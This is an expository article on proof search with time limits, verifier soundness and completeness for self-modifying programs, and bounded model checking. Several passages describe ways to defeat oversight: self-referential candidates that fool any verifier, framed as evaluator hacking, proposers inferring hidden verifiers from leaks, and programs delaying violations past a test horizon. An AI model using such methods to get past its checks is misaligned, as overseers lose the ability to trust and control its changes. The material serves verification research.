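# Proof Search with a Time Limit in Self-Modifying Programs

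## Self-modification, formal proof and undecidability

A self-modifying program can change its own code, from a single function to the whole program. The resulting program, called the successor, can behave differently from its predecessor, and an error in the new code can disable the checks that would have caught the next error. Designers therefore use a verifier, a procedure that examines each proposed change and accepts or rejects it before the new code runs.

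The strictest verifiers require a formal proof that the successor is safe, or that it performs better than the old program. The search for such a proof can take any amount of time and may never end. Designers therefore set a time limit, called the cutoff, and decide beforehand what the program does if the search reaches it without an answer. Usually the program keeps its old code. The need for a cutoff stems from theorems about proof and computation that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and other logicians proved from 1931 onwards.

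Many current systems rely on weaker evidence than proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe AI agents that propose code patches, new prompts or new model weights for themselves. A test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer then determines whether each change is accepted. The theory covers all of these because it treats a program as a finite text. Every finite text corresponds to a number, so a program can take another program's code, or its own, as input. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, models self-modification as a computable operation on these numbers that turns the current program's code into its successor's.

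### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof system consists of a precise language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries by a rule. The last entry is the theorem. The standard textbook example is Peano arithmetic, a system for reasoning about the whole numbers. Another is Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which mathematicians and software engineers use.

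Checking a proof takes no ingenuity. A program compares each line of the proof with the axioms and rules, and stops no later than the last line. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that the sizes of the proof and the sentence to be proved limit in advance how many steps the check can take.

The simplest way to look for a proof of a sentence is to write out every string of symbols in order of length and check each one. This search eventually finds a proof if there is one, and otherwise runs forever. A long run of failures doesn't show whether a proof is still to come or doesn't exist. Cleverer searches try the candidates in a different order, which changes how long a proof takes to find, but they have the same limitation.

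Proof is worth this effort because safety claims usually cover infinitely many situations. A claim that a program never performs a forbidden operation covers every input and every number of steps. Testing can refute such a claim by finding one bad run, but it cannot establish the claim because it checks only finitely many runs. A finite proof can cover all the runs, most often using an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the forbidden operation. For example, if a program sets a counter to 0 and adds 2 forever, the invariant is that the counter is even. It holds at the start because 0 is even, and it remains true after any number of steps because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. The counter therefore never shows 7, which is odd.

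Logicians call a question with infinitely many cases, such as whether a given program ever halts, "undecidable" when no single procedure answers every case correctly in finite time. A single case is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A sentence is "unprovable" in a particular proof system if it has no proof there, though it may have one in a stronger system. Kang and Kim accordingly warn against the common misreading that, because no procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones, nobody can prove a particular program safe.

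### Four theorems about the limits of proof and computation

**The halting problem.** In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Even a single program can be hard to settle. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first even number that is not such a sum. This program halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, replaces the halt with a forbidden operation, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, as expected, since mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

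Undecidability also makes some truths unprovable. Suppose a proof system proved only true statements and, for every program, proved either that it halts or that it runs forever. Searching for both proofs in parallel would then always find one, which would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible. So for any system that proves only true statements, there is a program that runs forever but that the system can't prove runs forever. Some safe programs likewise can't be proved safe, because a program can carry out an arbitrary computation first and do something unsafe only if that computation ends.

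**Rice's theorem.** Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in the early 1950s. He proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes rather than how its text reads, and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it outputs 1 when it starts on input 0. The theorem does not cover properties of the text, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a procedure can easily check.

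A forbidden action during a run is not part of the function that a program computes, so Kang and Kim derive the undecidability of safety directly from the halting problem. They make the mild assumptions that at least one unsafe program exists and that running a harmless simulation beforehand neither causes nor prevents that program's violation.

Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the program's next change to itself. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety. Undecidability alone does not imply this. Suppose a program adopts only changes approved by a verifier that never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and that property includes keeping the verifier in place. Every successor then has the property,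 however much else about it changes, though the program will reject some good changes.

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that a consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic can express the sentence "no proof in Peano arithmetic ends in 0 = 1", but it cannot prove that sentence unless it is inconsistent. Standard set theory does prove it, but cannot prove its own consistency unless it, too, is inconsistent.

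Kang and Kim argue that a consistent system T never proves an unsafe program safe. Suppose T proves that a program never misbehaves, but the program does misbehave on some input after a finite number of steps. T can reproduce that run step by step as a proof that the program misbehaves, so T would prove both a statement and its negation. However, T cannot prove its own consistency, so every safety proof in T rests on one assumption that T leaves unproved. Kang and Kim still count this as a gain, because all proofs in T share the same assumption and logicians have studied it for a century, whereas the safety of each new program is a new claim.

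**Löb's theorem.** The sentence □φ expresses, within the proof system, that φ has a proof. The principle "if φ is provable, then φ is true", written □φ → φ, is called reflection. Anyone who relies on a proof system takes this principle for granted, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system with enough arithmetic proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. For example, Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not prove "1 + 1 = 3", so it does not prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 has a proof, then 1 + 1 = 3" either. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

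Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Gödel had studied a sentence that expresses its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether one that expresses its own provability is provable. For such a sentence φ, □φ → φ holds by construction, so Löb's theorem yields a proof of φ.

### Sound and complete verifiers

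A verifier is sound if it never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and complete if it accepts every change that has it. An unsound verifier can let harmful changes through, while an incomplete one can reject useful changes.

The word "sound" also describes a proof system that proves only true statements, and one kind of soundness can hold without the other. A sound proof system is of little use if the program that checks its proofs has a bug. Kang and Kim cite Lean as an example. Its release 4.34.0 fixed three soundness bugs found in adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a falsehood in two separate ways.

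To make "improvement" exact, Moser and colleagues assign each program p a score J(p). The score stands for what the designers really care about, and nothing requires it to be computable. Their main example is very simple:

- J(p) = 1 if program p, started on input 0, halts and outputs 1.
- J(p) = 0 if p outputs anything else or never halts.

A change from p to q is an improvement when J(q) > J(p). A verifier V(p, q) receives both codes, always halts, and returns 1 to accept the change or 0 to reject it. V is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

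### A candidate that defeats any verifier

Moser and colleagues prove that no always-halting verifier is both sound and complete. For each such verifier, they construct a candidate that is good if the verifier rejects it and bad if the verifier accepts it.

1. Let the old program p be one that halts on input 0 and outputs 0. Its score is J(p) = 0.
2. For any program code e, write a new program f(e) with these instructions: on input 0, compute V(p, e); if the result is 1, output 0; if the result is 0, output 1. Producing f(e) from e is a matter of text editing, since it only pastes the number e into a fixed template.
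3. Apply the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. For every computable way f of transforming program codes, there is a program q that behaves exactly as f(q) does. Programs that print their own source text are a familiar relative. In the present case q computes V(p, q), the verdict on itself, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies.
4. Suppose V accepts, so V(p, q) = 1. Then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The change is no improvement, and V is unsound.
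5. Suppose V rejects, so V(p, q) = 0. Then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, which is greater than J(p). The change is an improvement, and V is incomplete.

V must give one of the two answers, so it fails either way.

The proof uses the assumption that V always halts in only one place. If V ran forever on the pair (p, q), then q would also run forever and score 0. V would have made no mistake, but it would never have given an answer either. A designer can therefore avoid the contradiction by using a verifier that sometimes fails to halt, but a program waiting for its answer might wait forever.

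A sound verifier must reject q, and its rejection makes q a real improvement. Anyone who knows that the verifier is sound can therefore see that it has rejected a good change. Adding q to a list of exceptions fixes only that case, because the amended verifier is a new program and the same five steps produce a new candidate against it.

The argument works for any score J that depends on what a program does and not on how its text reads, as long as two attainable kinds of behaviour have different scores. The candidate then imitates the worse behaviour if it is accepted and the better one if it is rejected. Success rate on a set of tasks and expected reward in a simulated environment both fit this description.

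Moser and colleagues say that the ingredients are classical. Once the old program p is fixed, "q is an improvement on p" is a property of what q computes, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide it. The direct proof adds an explicit candidate, built from the verifier's own code. They see this construction as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which an AI system learns to satisfy its grader instead of doing the task. The comparison fits cases where a proposer can predict the verdict and make its behavior depend on it. But much evaluator hacking needs no self-reference and happens because the grader measures the wrong thing, whereas the theorem concerns a verifier that is designed to measure exactly the right score and still fails.

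### Searching for an improvement, flipping coins and hiding the verifier

Moser and colleagues prove that no always-halting searcher can do the following for every proposal generator, even if it can read the generator's code: return an improvement from the generator's list of possible successors whenever the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found none. Such a searcher might be enough for self-modification, and its task is easier than judging every candidate correctly because it need not classify the candidates it doesn't return.

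This time the self-reference is in the generator. The first candidate on its list is a program q, and every later one is a copy of the old program p, which scores 0. By Kleene's theorem, q can contain the code of the generator that lists it. On input 0, q runs the searcher on that generator and compares the result with its own code. It outputs 0 if the searcher picked q, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If it does not, q is an improvement, so the searcher should return something, but the only other program on the list is p. Whether it returns p or reports that it found nothing, it breaks one of the two demands.

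Letting the verifier flip coins does not avoid the impossibility result, even though q cannot contradict a verdict that depends on a coin flip. Suppose a verifier halts however its coins fall and gives the correct verdict on each change with probability at least 2/3. Its possible coin sequences form a tree with two-way branching and no endless branch. Such a tree is finite, so an ordinary program can follow every branch and compute the exact probability of acceptance. If that program accepts exactly when the probability is at least 1/2, it always halts and is always right, so it is a sound and complete verifier, which cannot exist. Pérez-Acle gives a second proof that allows some endless branches. His deterministic program simulates all coin sequences for one step, then two, then three, and so on, until the total probability of one verdict exceeds 1/2, and then gives that verdict. The correct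 verdict eventually passes 1/2 because its probability is at least 2/3, while the wrong verdict never exceeds 1/3.

Hiding the verifier's code may stop a particular attacker, because a proposer who cannot see the code cannot carry out the five steps above. But the pair (p, q) on which the verifier fails still exists, so the claim that the verifier is sound and complete for all changes remains false. Secrecy also weakens as a proposer learns to predict the verdict from the leaks that Moser and colleagues list: direct queries, the record of past acceptances and rejections, and reviewers' comments. Giving the verifier a memory that changes between queries does not help either, because it acts as a fixed verifier in each state it can reach, and some candidate defeats it in that state.

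### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only having both guarantees at once. A verifier can be trivially sound by rejecting every change or trivially complete by accepting every change. A more useful compromise is to accept a change only if it comes with a certificate, which is finite evidence, such as a proof, that the successor scores higher. Such a verifier always halts because it only checks the proof it receives, and it is sound if the proof system is sound. The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, follows this design.

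Completeness is then impossible. A program could list every change that has a valid proof by going through all proofs in turn, but no program can list every change that is an improvement under the score above. Doing so would include establishing that non-halting old programs never halt. Moser and colleagues conclude that a proof-checking verifier misses infinitely many real improvements.

Pérez-Acle shows that any sound method of certifying programs as safe fails to certify some short, safe program. For a given method, he writes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound method can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe without a certificate. The program consists of the code of the certificate checker plus a fixed amount of wrapping. He built such programs for four simple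 certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapping took fewer than 950 characters each time. None of the certifiers certified the program built for it, and none of these programs performed a forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

Kang and Kim accept that, in principle, Turing's theorem does not apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a verifier could examine every state that the machine can reach. With billions of bits this is infeasible, so a verifier for real machines still needs proofs that avoid going through the states one by one.

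Restricting the programs is more practical, because a verifier does not have to classify every possible program. Pérez-Acle asks for a set that contains every program the verifier must admit and no program it must refuse. Other harmless programs may be in the set or outside it. A verifier that always halts can meet these requirements if and only if a decidable set of this kind exists. His smallest example is the class of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. Reading a program's text is enough to tell whether it belongs to the class, and every member is safe. Larger classes allow more useful programs, as long as membership stays decidable and the class contains no forbidden program.

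The theorem covers only fully automatic verifiers, so it does not apply to human judgement either. Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees when the searcher has a finite list of proposals and the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps.

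## What a proof search with a cutoff guarantees

A verifier that requires a proof must still give an answer when no proof turns up. It can do so by running a bounded proof search, which takes a sentence φ, such as "the successor never performs a forbidden operation", and a cutoff k. If k counts symbols, the search works as follows:

1. Write out every string of at most k symbols, shortest first.
2. Check each string. If it is a valid proof of φ, stop and report "proof found". If it is a valid proof of ¬φ, the negation of φ, stop and report "refutation found".
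3. After the last string, report "timeout".

The search always halts, because there are finitely many strings of at most k symbols and each check halts. In a consistent system, φ and ¬φ cannot both have proofs, so the order of the strings does not affect the result.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code and use such a search to predict each other's actions. The search function returns "true" if φ has a proof of at most k symbols and "false" otherwise. "False" therefore covers both refutations and timeouts, and a program has to search again for ¬φ to tell them apart. The search is finite, but in this simple form it is far too slow to run. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives more than 10¹⁶⁹ strings of length 100. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what the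 searches would find instead of running them.

Practical searches are more sophisticated, and their cutoff usually limits computing time instead of proof length. A timeout then shows only that the search has not reached a proof or refutation. It does not rule out one of at most k symbols, as a timeout under a length cutoff does, and a search in a different order might have found a short proof in time.

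### The meaning of a timeout

People can easily infer too much from a failed search, so the table separates four statements. In it, φ means "the successor is safe", and □ₖ φ is the sentence in the proof system that expresses "φ has a proof of at most k symbols".

| Statement | Notation | Meaning for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| φ has no proof within k | ⊬ₖ φ | No proof of its safety has k symbols or fewer. |
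| ¬φ has a proof within k | ⊢ₖ ¬φ | Some proof that it is unsafe has k symbols or fewer. |
| The system proves that φ has no proof within k | ⊢ ¬□ₖ φ | The absence of a short safety proof is itself a theorem. |
| φ is false | ¬φ is true | It is unsafe, whether or not anyone can prove it. |

In a sound system, each of the other three statements implies that φ has no proof within k. The converse fails for two of them, because φ can lack a proof within k without being false or refutable. For example, if k is 3 symbols, "2 + 2 = 4" has no proof within k, because every proof ends with the sentence it proves and this sentence has five symbols.

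If φ has no proof of at most k symbols, the system can prove this by checking every string of up to k symbols. But that proof may be far longer than k symbols, so finding it may require a larger cutoff than the original search had.

If a safety claim is false, a record of the run that breaks the rule always refutes it in some finite length, but a false claim that a program eventually halts may have no refutation.

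### Keeping the old code after a timeout

The verifier accepts a change when the search finds a proof, rejects it when the search finds a refutation, and takes a default action when the search finds neither within the cutoff k. If the default is to keep the old code, the verifier accepts a change only when it has a proof, and in a sound system everything with a proof is true. The verifier is therefore sound for every k. Raising k can make it accept more good changes, but no bad ones. At k = 0 it rejects everything, so it is the trivially sound verifier of the previous section.

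In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) includes the default of keeping the current code in the theorem that his machine has to prove. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher, and it rewrites its code only after proving that switching now gives higher utility than the default. The default includes continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that the rewrite is worth more than waiting, after counting the computing time that both options use.

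Soundness concerns only the changes a verifier accepts, so it does not guarantee that the old program is good. If the old code has a dangerous fault that the proposed change would repair, a timeout leaves the fault in place. Designers who doubt the old program may prefer to stop it when the search times out.

### Three premises behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the axioms are sound, the description of the program and its hardware is correct, and the specification matches what the designers meant. Any of these conditions can fail even when every step of the proof is valid.

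Axioms can be consistent without being sound. By Gödel's second theorem, adding the axiom "some proof in Peano arithmetic ends in 0 = 1" to Peano arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Suppose a program q searches for such a proof and outputs 1 when it finds one. The enlarged system proves that q outputs 1, so a verifier using it would accept q as a replacement for a program that outputs 0. But q actually runs forever. Consistency is enough to trust a proof that a program never does something, as Kang and Kim's argument showed, but not a proof that a program will eventually do something useful.

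Axioms also describe the hardware. In Schmidhuber's example for a 64-bit processor, the instruction pointer goes up by one at each step, provided that it is below its maximum and no jump is due. Without such conditions, the system can prove something false about the real machine. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 2, and the designers describe it with the ordinary axioms for whole numbers. The system then proves that the counter never returns to 0, but a 64-bit register overflows and shows 0 again after 2⁶³ additions. A hardware fault can also make a proved conclusion false, because the proof is about the processor as the axioms describe it.

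A construction by Moser and colleagues shows how a specification can differ from what its designers meant. Suppose a program solves ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on each, and the specification counts only tasks solved within the limit. The program scores 0. Its proposed successor solves one task within the limit and eight after it, and gets the last one wrong. The specified score rises from 0 to 1, while the number of tasks solved falls from ten to nine. The proof of improvement is valid, so the verifier accepts a worse program, and neither a longer search nor stronger axioms would prevent this.

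### Accepting after a timeout

If the default is to accept, the verifier rejects only the changes it has refuted. If the proof system is sound, the verifier never rejects a good change, so it is complete. But the verifier is no longer sound, because it accepts every bad change whose refutation lies beyond the cutoff, and at k = 0 it accepts every change.

Pérez-Acle studies a test of this kind, which runs a program for H steps and accepts it unless it performs a forbidden operation in those steps. The program is required never to perform a forbidden operation, but the test checks only the first H steps. One of his programs counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. For every H, this program passes the test if d is large enough.

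He also applied the test to 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. With H = 8, it missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions and none of those with 4. With H = 128 or more, it missed none at any length. Random programs rarely delay a violation for long, but someone who knows H can write a program that delays its violation until the test is over. Results on random programs are therefore weak evidence of how the test would perform against a proposer that can learn from the verifier's past decisions.

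Each unsafe program commits its violation after finitely many steps, so a high enough cutoff will expose it. But if the verifier accepts by default, no single cutoff works for all programs, and by the time the cutoff is raised, the verifier has already let the unsafe programs it missed run.

Duclaux and colleagues compare the two defaults in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their program DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof within k that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof within k that its opponent will defect. When the two meet with the same cutoff, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which is the worst outcome for CupodBot.

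The result follows from a symmetry in the proof system, which treats the two actions alike. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each program into the other, so their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. A sound proof system cannot prove a false statement, so both searches fail and both programs take their default action. DupocBot does defect, but CupodBot cannot prove this within k, even if both cutoffs are raised together.

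### Improvements that have no proof

Keeping the old code avoids such errors but can miss improvements. Schmidhuber gives two reasons for these misses. The axioms may be too weak to prove that a rewrite is useful, or a proof may exist but need more time or memory than the machine has. A higher cutoff helps only in the second case.

As the previous section reported, any sound verifier that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. Moser and colleagues argue that this happens because no procedure can compute the old program's score in every case. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately. Replacing p with q is then an improvement exactly when p scores 0. If the proof system proved every true improvement, anyone could compute the score of any program p by running p while searching for a proof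 that q improves on it. The run would eventually halt and output 1 if p scores 1, and the search would eventually find a proof if p scores 0. But Rice's theorem rules out computing this score for every program, so some improvements have no proof.

There must be infinitely many improvements that the verifier cannot confirm. If there were only finitely many, designers could add them to the verifier as a list of exceptions, and the extended verifier would confirm every improvement.

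The obstacle disappears if the system can prove that the old program scores 0, for instance because that program visibly outputs 0. Any better program halts and outputs 1 after finitely many steps, and a record of those steps proves that it does. The search can therefore find any such program if its cutoff is high enough.

Safety claims have no such easy case, because a finite run never shows that a program will behave well forever. The verifier cannot certify Pérez-Acle's self-checking program, which misbehaves only if it finds a certificate of its own safety and is longer than the verifier by a fixed amount. A larger verifier with more axioms may certify that program, but it will miss a new self-checking program that is longer than the larger verifier by the same amount. The result gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest safe program that a verifier misses, so much shorter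 safe programs may also lack a certificate.

Anyone who accepts that the verifier is sound can see that the self-checking program is safe. Schmidhuber plays down unprovable improvements by saying that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. The self-checking program is a counterexample if "proof" means a proof in the machine's own system. That system does not assume its own soundness, but a person may be willing to.

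A verifier can fail to certify infinitely many safe programs, yet these may be a small share of the programs it is given. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language, and his sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe. The certified share may be much lower for longer programs and for programs written to defeat the verifier.

### Improvements whose proofs are too long

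The candidate that defeated every verifier in the previous section also shows that an improvement can be provable, but not within the cutoff. Suppose the verifier is a proof search with cutoff k that keeps the old code after a timeout, and the old program outputs 0. The candidate q runs the verifier on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. A sound verifier therefore rejects q, and this rejection makes q a real improvement.

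The record of q's run, including the whole failed search, is a proof of this improvement. Every such proof must have more than k symbols, or the verifier would have found one and accepted q. A verifier with a high enough cutoff does accept q, but there is a similar candidate that it doesn't accept.

Duclaux and colleagues use the same idea to show that a system cannot always prove within k symbols that a search with cutoff k has failed. Their program AntiBot searches for a proof within k symbols that AntiBot defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved a falsehood. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. If the system could always prove within k symbols that such a search had failed, it would have a proof within k symbols that AntiBot defects, but no such proof exists because the search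 failed.

Proofs can also be long without any self-reference, simply because a program has many cases to cover.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety policy. The receiver works out from the program's code which sentence needs a proof, then checks that the attached proof establishes exactly that sentence, so the receiver does not have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program on the way, the receiver rejects it unless the proof still establishes the required sentence, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy.

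When the supplier provides a proof, the verifier does not have to search for one. Trying all possible proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the length of the proof, as Schmidhuber points out, while checking a given proof takes one pass through it. The total computation falls only if the supplier has a better way of finding proofs. A self-modifying program that writes its own proofs still has to search for them, but it can do so in a part of itself that the verifier does not need to trust.

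Duclaux and colleagues divided the labour this way. Agents based on large language models wrote most of their 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Lean's proof checker examined every theorem, so as long as the checker worked correctly, the agents' errors could not make a false theorem pass. The researchers themselves designed the definitions and theorem statements. A reader still has to trust ten of these definitions and the library of formal logic they rest on.

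The three premises therefore remain necessary. A cutoff is also still necessary, because a supplier could otherwise keep the receiver busy checking an enormous proof. The receiver limits the size of the proofs it will check and treats a missing or oversized proof like a timeout.

Attached proofs do not make any more truths provable. Hasan (2026) recommends them as a response to incompleteness in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, output and applicable policy as one string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a sound proof system cannot prove both that such a string complies with its policy and that its complexity exceeds n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this kind and print its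 string, so the string's complexity would not exceed n.

He concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This does not follow, because the unprovable claim is that a case is highly complex. If the policy is a speed limit, for example, a verifier only has to read the speed in the output, however complex the rest of the string is. If the system has no proof that a case complies, the supplier has none to attach.

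### Changes that the verifier must accept

A verifier that misses infinitely many good changes may still accept all those that its designers need. Pérez-Acle makes this precise with three sets: P contains the programs that the verifier may admit, O those that it must admit, and A those that it does admit. The requirement is O ⊆ A ⊆ P. The verifier can accept or reject programs in P but outside O, whichever is easier.

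A verifier that always halts can meet this requirement exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. Such a verifier is itself a decision procedure for the set of programs it admits. Conversely, given a decision procedure for a suitable set, the verifier can run it. If the verifier may run forever on some programs, A need not be decidable. It is enough that some procedure eventually confirms every member of A and never confirms anything else.

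A proof search with cutoff k fits this scheme. The programs with a safety proof of at most k symbols form a decidable set, which is contained in P because the proof system is sound. The search meets its obligations if and only if every program in O has a safety proof of at most k symbols. Designers can therefore choose k based on the changes they need, such as routine optimisations that all have short proofs of the same form.

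Making some programs optional does not always help. Pérez-Acle supposes that each program arrives tagged as mandatory or optional, and that the verifier must admit every safe program tagged mandatory. Infinitely many safe submissions remain optional, but even a verifier with no time limit cannot meet this requirement, because any safe program could be tagged mandatory and no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program.

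Very simple rules can also exclude many good programs. In an exhaustive study of small machines with a fixed number of internal states, the rule was to admit only machines whose description contained no forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. Undecidability did not cause this loss, because machines this small can be classified exactly.

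Sometimes designers can change the requirement to one that a finite record of a run can establish. No finite record can establish that a program never acts without permission, but one can establish that a program publishes a signed statement before its first action, and nothing the program does later can undo this. A verifier that runs each program and waits will eventually confirm every program that meets such a requirement. With a cutoff, it misses only the programs that take too long to meet it.

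## Limiting the search and limiting the behaviour that is judged

A cutoff limits how long a verifier searches for a proof, but the sentence it tries to prove can still cover every step a program will ever take. Designers can also limit the behaviour that is judged by choosing a number of steps T, called the horizon, and replacing "the program never performs a forbidden operation" with "the program performs no forbidden operation in its first T steps".

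Engineers call both limits timeouts, and a single system can use both. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) is a study of language models that suggest intermediate statements for proofs about hardware. The researchers screened suggestions over 30 steps of the circuit's behaviour, which is a horizon, and stopped every query to the proof tool after 120 seconds, which is a cutoff.

### One program under both limits

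Consider a program with three lines:

1. Set x to 0.
2. If x is odd, perform the forbidden operation.
3. Add 2 to x and go back to line 2.

A verifier with a horizon of 1,000 runs the program for 1,000 steps and finds that x is even at each step. This shows that the first 1,000 steps are safe, but not whether step 1,001 is. A larger horizon covers more steps but still leaves the steps beyond it unchecked.

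A proof search can instead use the invariant from the first section, that x is always even. The proof by induction takes a few lines and covers the whole endless run. If the search finds this proof before the cutoff, the verifier can accept the program permanently. Otherwise the search times out, and the verifier has established nothing about any step.

Raising the cutoff lets the search find more proofs of the same sentence, whereas raising the horizon changes the sentence to be proved. Suppose line 3 adds 3 instead of 2 once x has reached 2,000. The program then performs the forbidden operation after about 2,000 steps. A verifier with a horizon of 1,000 accepts this program, which is correct for the 1,000-step requirement but wrong for the original one. A sound proof search for the original requirement rejects the program or times out, whatever its cutoff.

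When the requirement is that a program must eventually do something, such as output 1, a horizon of T steps causes the opposite error. There are no false successes, because any program that outputs 1 within T steps has met the requirement. But the verifier misses every program that needs more than T steps.

### Checking all runs up to a horizon

An ordinary test follows one run on one input. Bounded model checking covers every input and every possible run up to the horizon at once. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, describe how it turns the question into one large formula. Let I(s) mean that s is a starting state, N(s, s′) that the system can go from s to s′ in one step, and B(s) that s is a forbidden state. The formula for horizon T is

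I(s₀) ∧ N(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ N(s_{T−1}, s_T) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(s_T)).

A general-purpose solver then looks for states s₀ to s_T that make the formula true. If it finds them, they form a run that breaks the rule. If it shows there are none, no run breaks the rule within T steps.

Biere and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that share a resource but must never use it at the same time. Two bits record which processes are using it. The system starts in state 00, and state 11 is forbidden. They add a fault that lets the system go from 10 to 11. With T = 2, the solver finds the run 00, 10, 11. With T = 1, the formula has no solution, so the fault goes undetected.

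The method finds shallow errors quickly but needs much more computation as the horizon grows. In 2003, Biere and colleagues reported that it usually outperformed the older technique of binary decision diagrams only up to 60 or 80 steps. Solvers have improved since, but in *ESBMC*, a survey of the bounded model checker that Cordeiro helped to found and still leads, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report that memory use can still become prohibitive beyond 500 steps. The solver therefore needs its own cutoff, and if it reaches that cutoff, even the T-step question remains open.

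Checking a program up to a finite horizon is sometimes enough to cover all its behaviour. If a loop can run at most twice, checking two rounds is enough, as *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) shows for a small example. Every system with finitely many states has a completeness threshold, a horizon long enough that a system with no errors within it has none at all. For a rule against reaching a forbidden state, a sufficient horizon is the number of steps within which every reachable state can be reached. That number is hard to compute, so Biere and colleagues also give a larger one that is easier to find, the length of the longest run that begins in a starting state and never repeats a state.

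The threshold can be far too large to use. A circuit that counts with n bits needs about n components but has 2ⁿ states. If x in the three-line program is a 64-bit register, going through all its values takes 2⁶³ − 1 additions, or about 292 years at a billion additions per second. If x is an unlimited whole number, the program never runs out of new states.

*Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) applies the idea to the size of a program's input. A check might cover only arrays with fewer than ten entries. The researchers look for conditions under which such a bounded proof of memory safety holds for arrays of every size.

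### Induction over several steps

The method of k-induction, which Mary Sheeran and colleagues proposed in 2000, combines bounded model checking with a proof about all later steps. The k in its name is a number of program steps, not the cutoff on a proof search. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) describes three checks, which a tool carries out for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on:

1. **Base case.** Use bounded model checking to look for a violation in the first k steps. If there is one, the program is unsafe.
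2. **Forward condition.** Check whether any run can go on to new states beyond those steps. If none can, the program is safe because the tool has examined all its behaviour.
3. **Inductive step.** Look for k consecutive states without a violation that lead to a violation in the next state. These states may come from anywhere, including parts of the state space that the program never reaches. If no such sequence exists, the program is safe forever.

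For the three-line program, the inductive step succeeds at k = 1 because adding 2 to an even number never gives an odd one. Now suppose line 2 performs the forbidden operation only if x = 7. The program is still safe, but the inductive step fails at k = 1 because x = 5 does not trigger the forbidden operation but leads to x = 7. It fails at k = 2 because of the sequence 3, 5, 7, and if x may be any integer, it fails for every k. The inductive step does not use the fact that the program never reaches these odd numbers.

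An additional invariant can rule out such states. If the tool first proves that x is never negative, the inductive step succeeds at k = 4, because only three states, 1, 3 and 5, can come before 7. If it instead proves that x is always even, k = 1 is enough. *Software Verification with PDR* notes that real safety properties often fail the inductive step for every k, so a large part of the work is finding such invariants.

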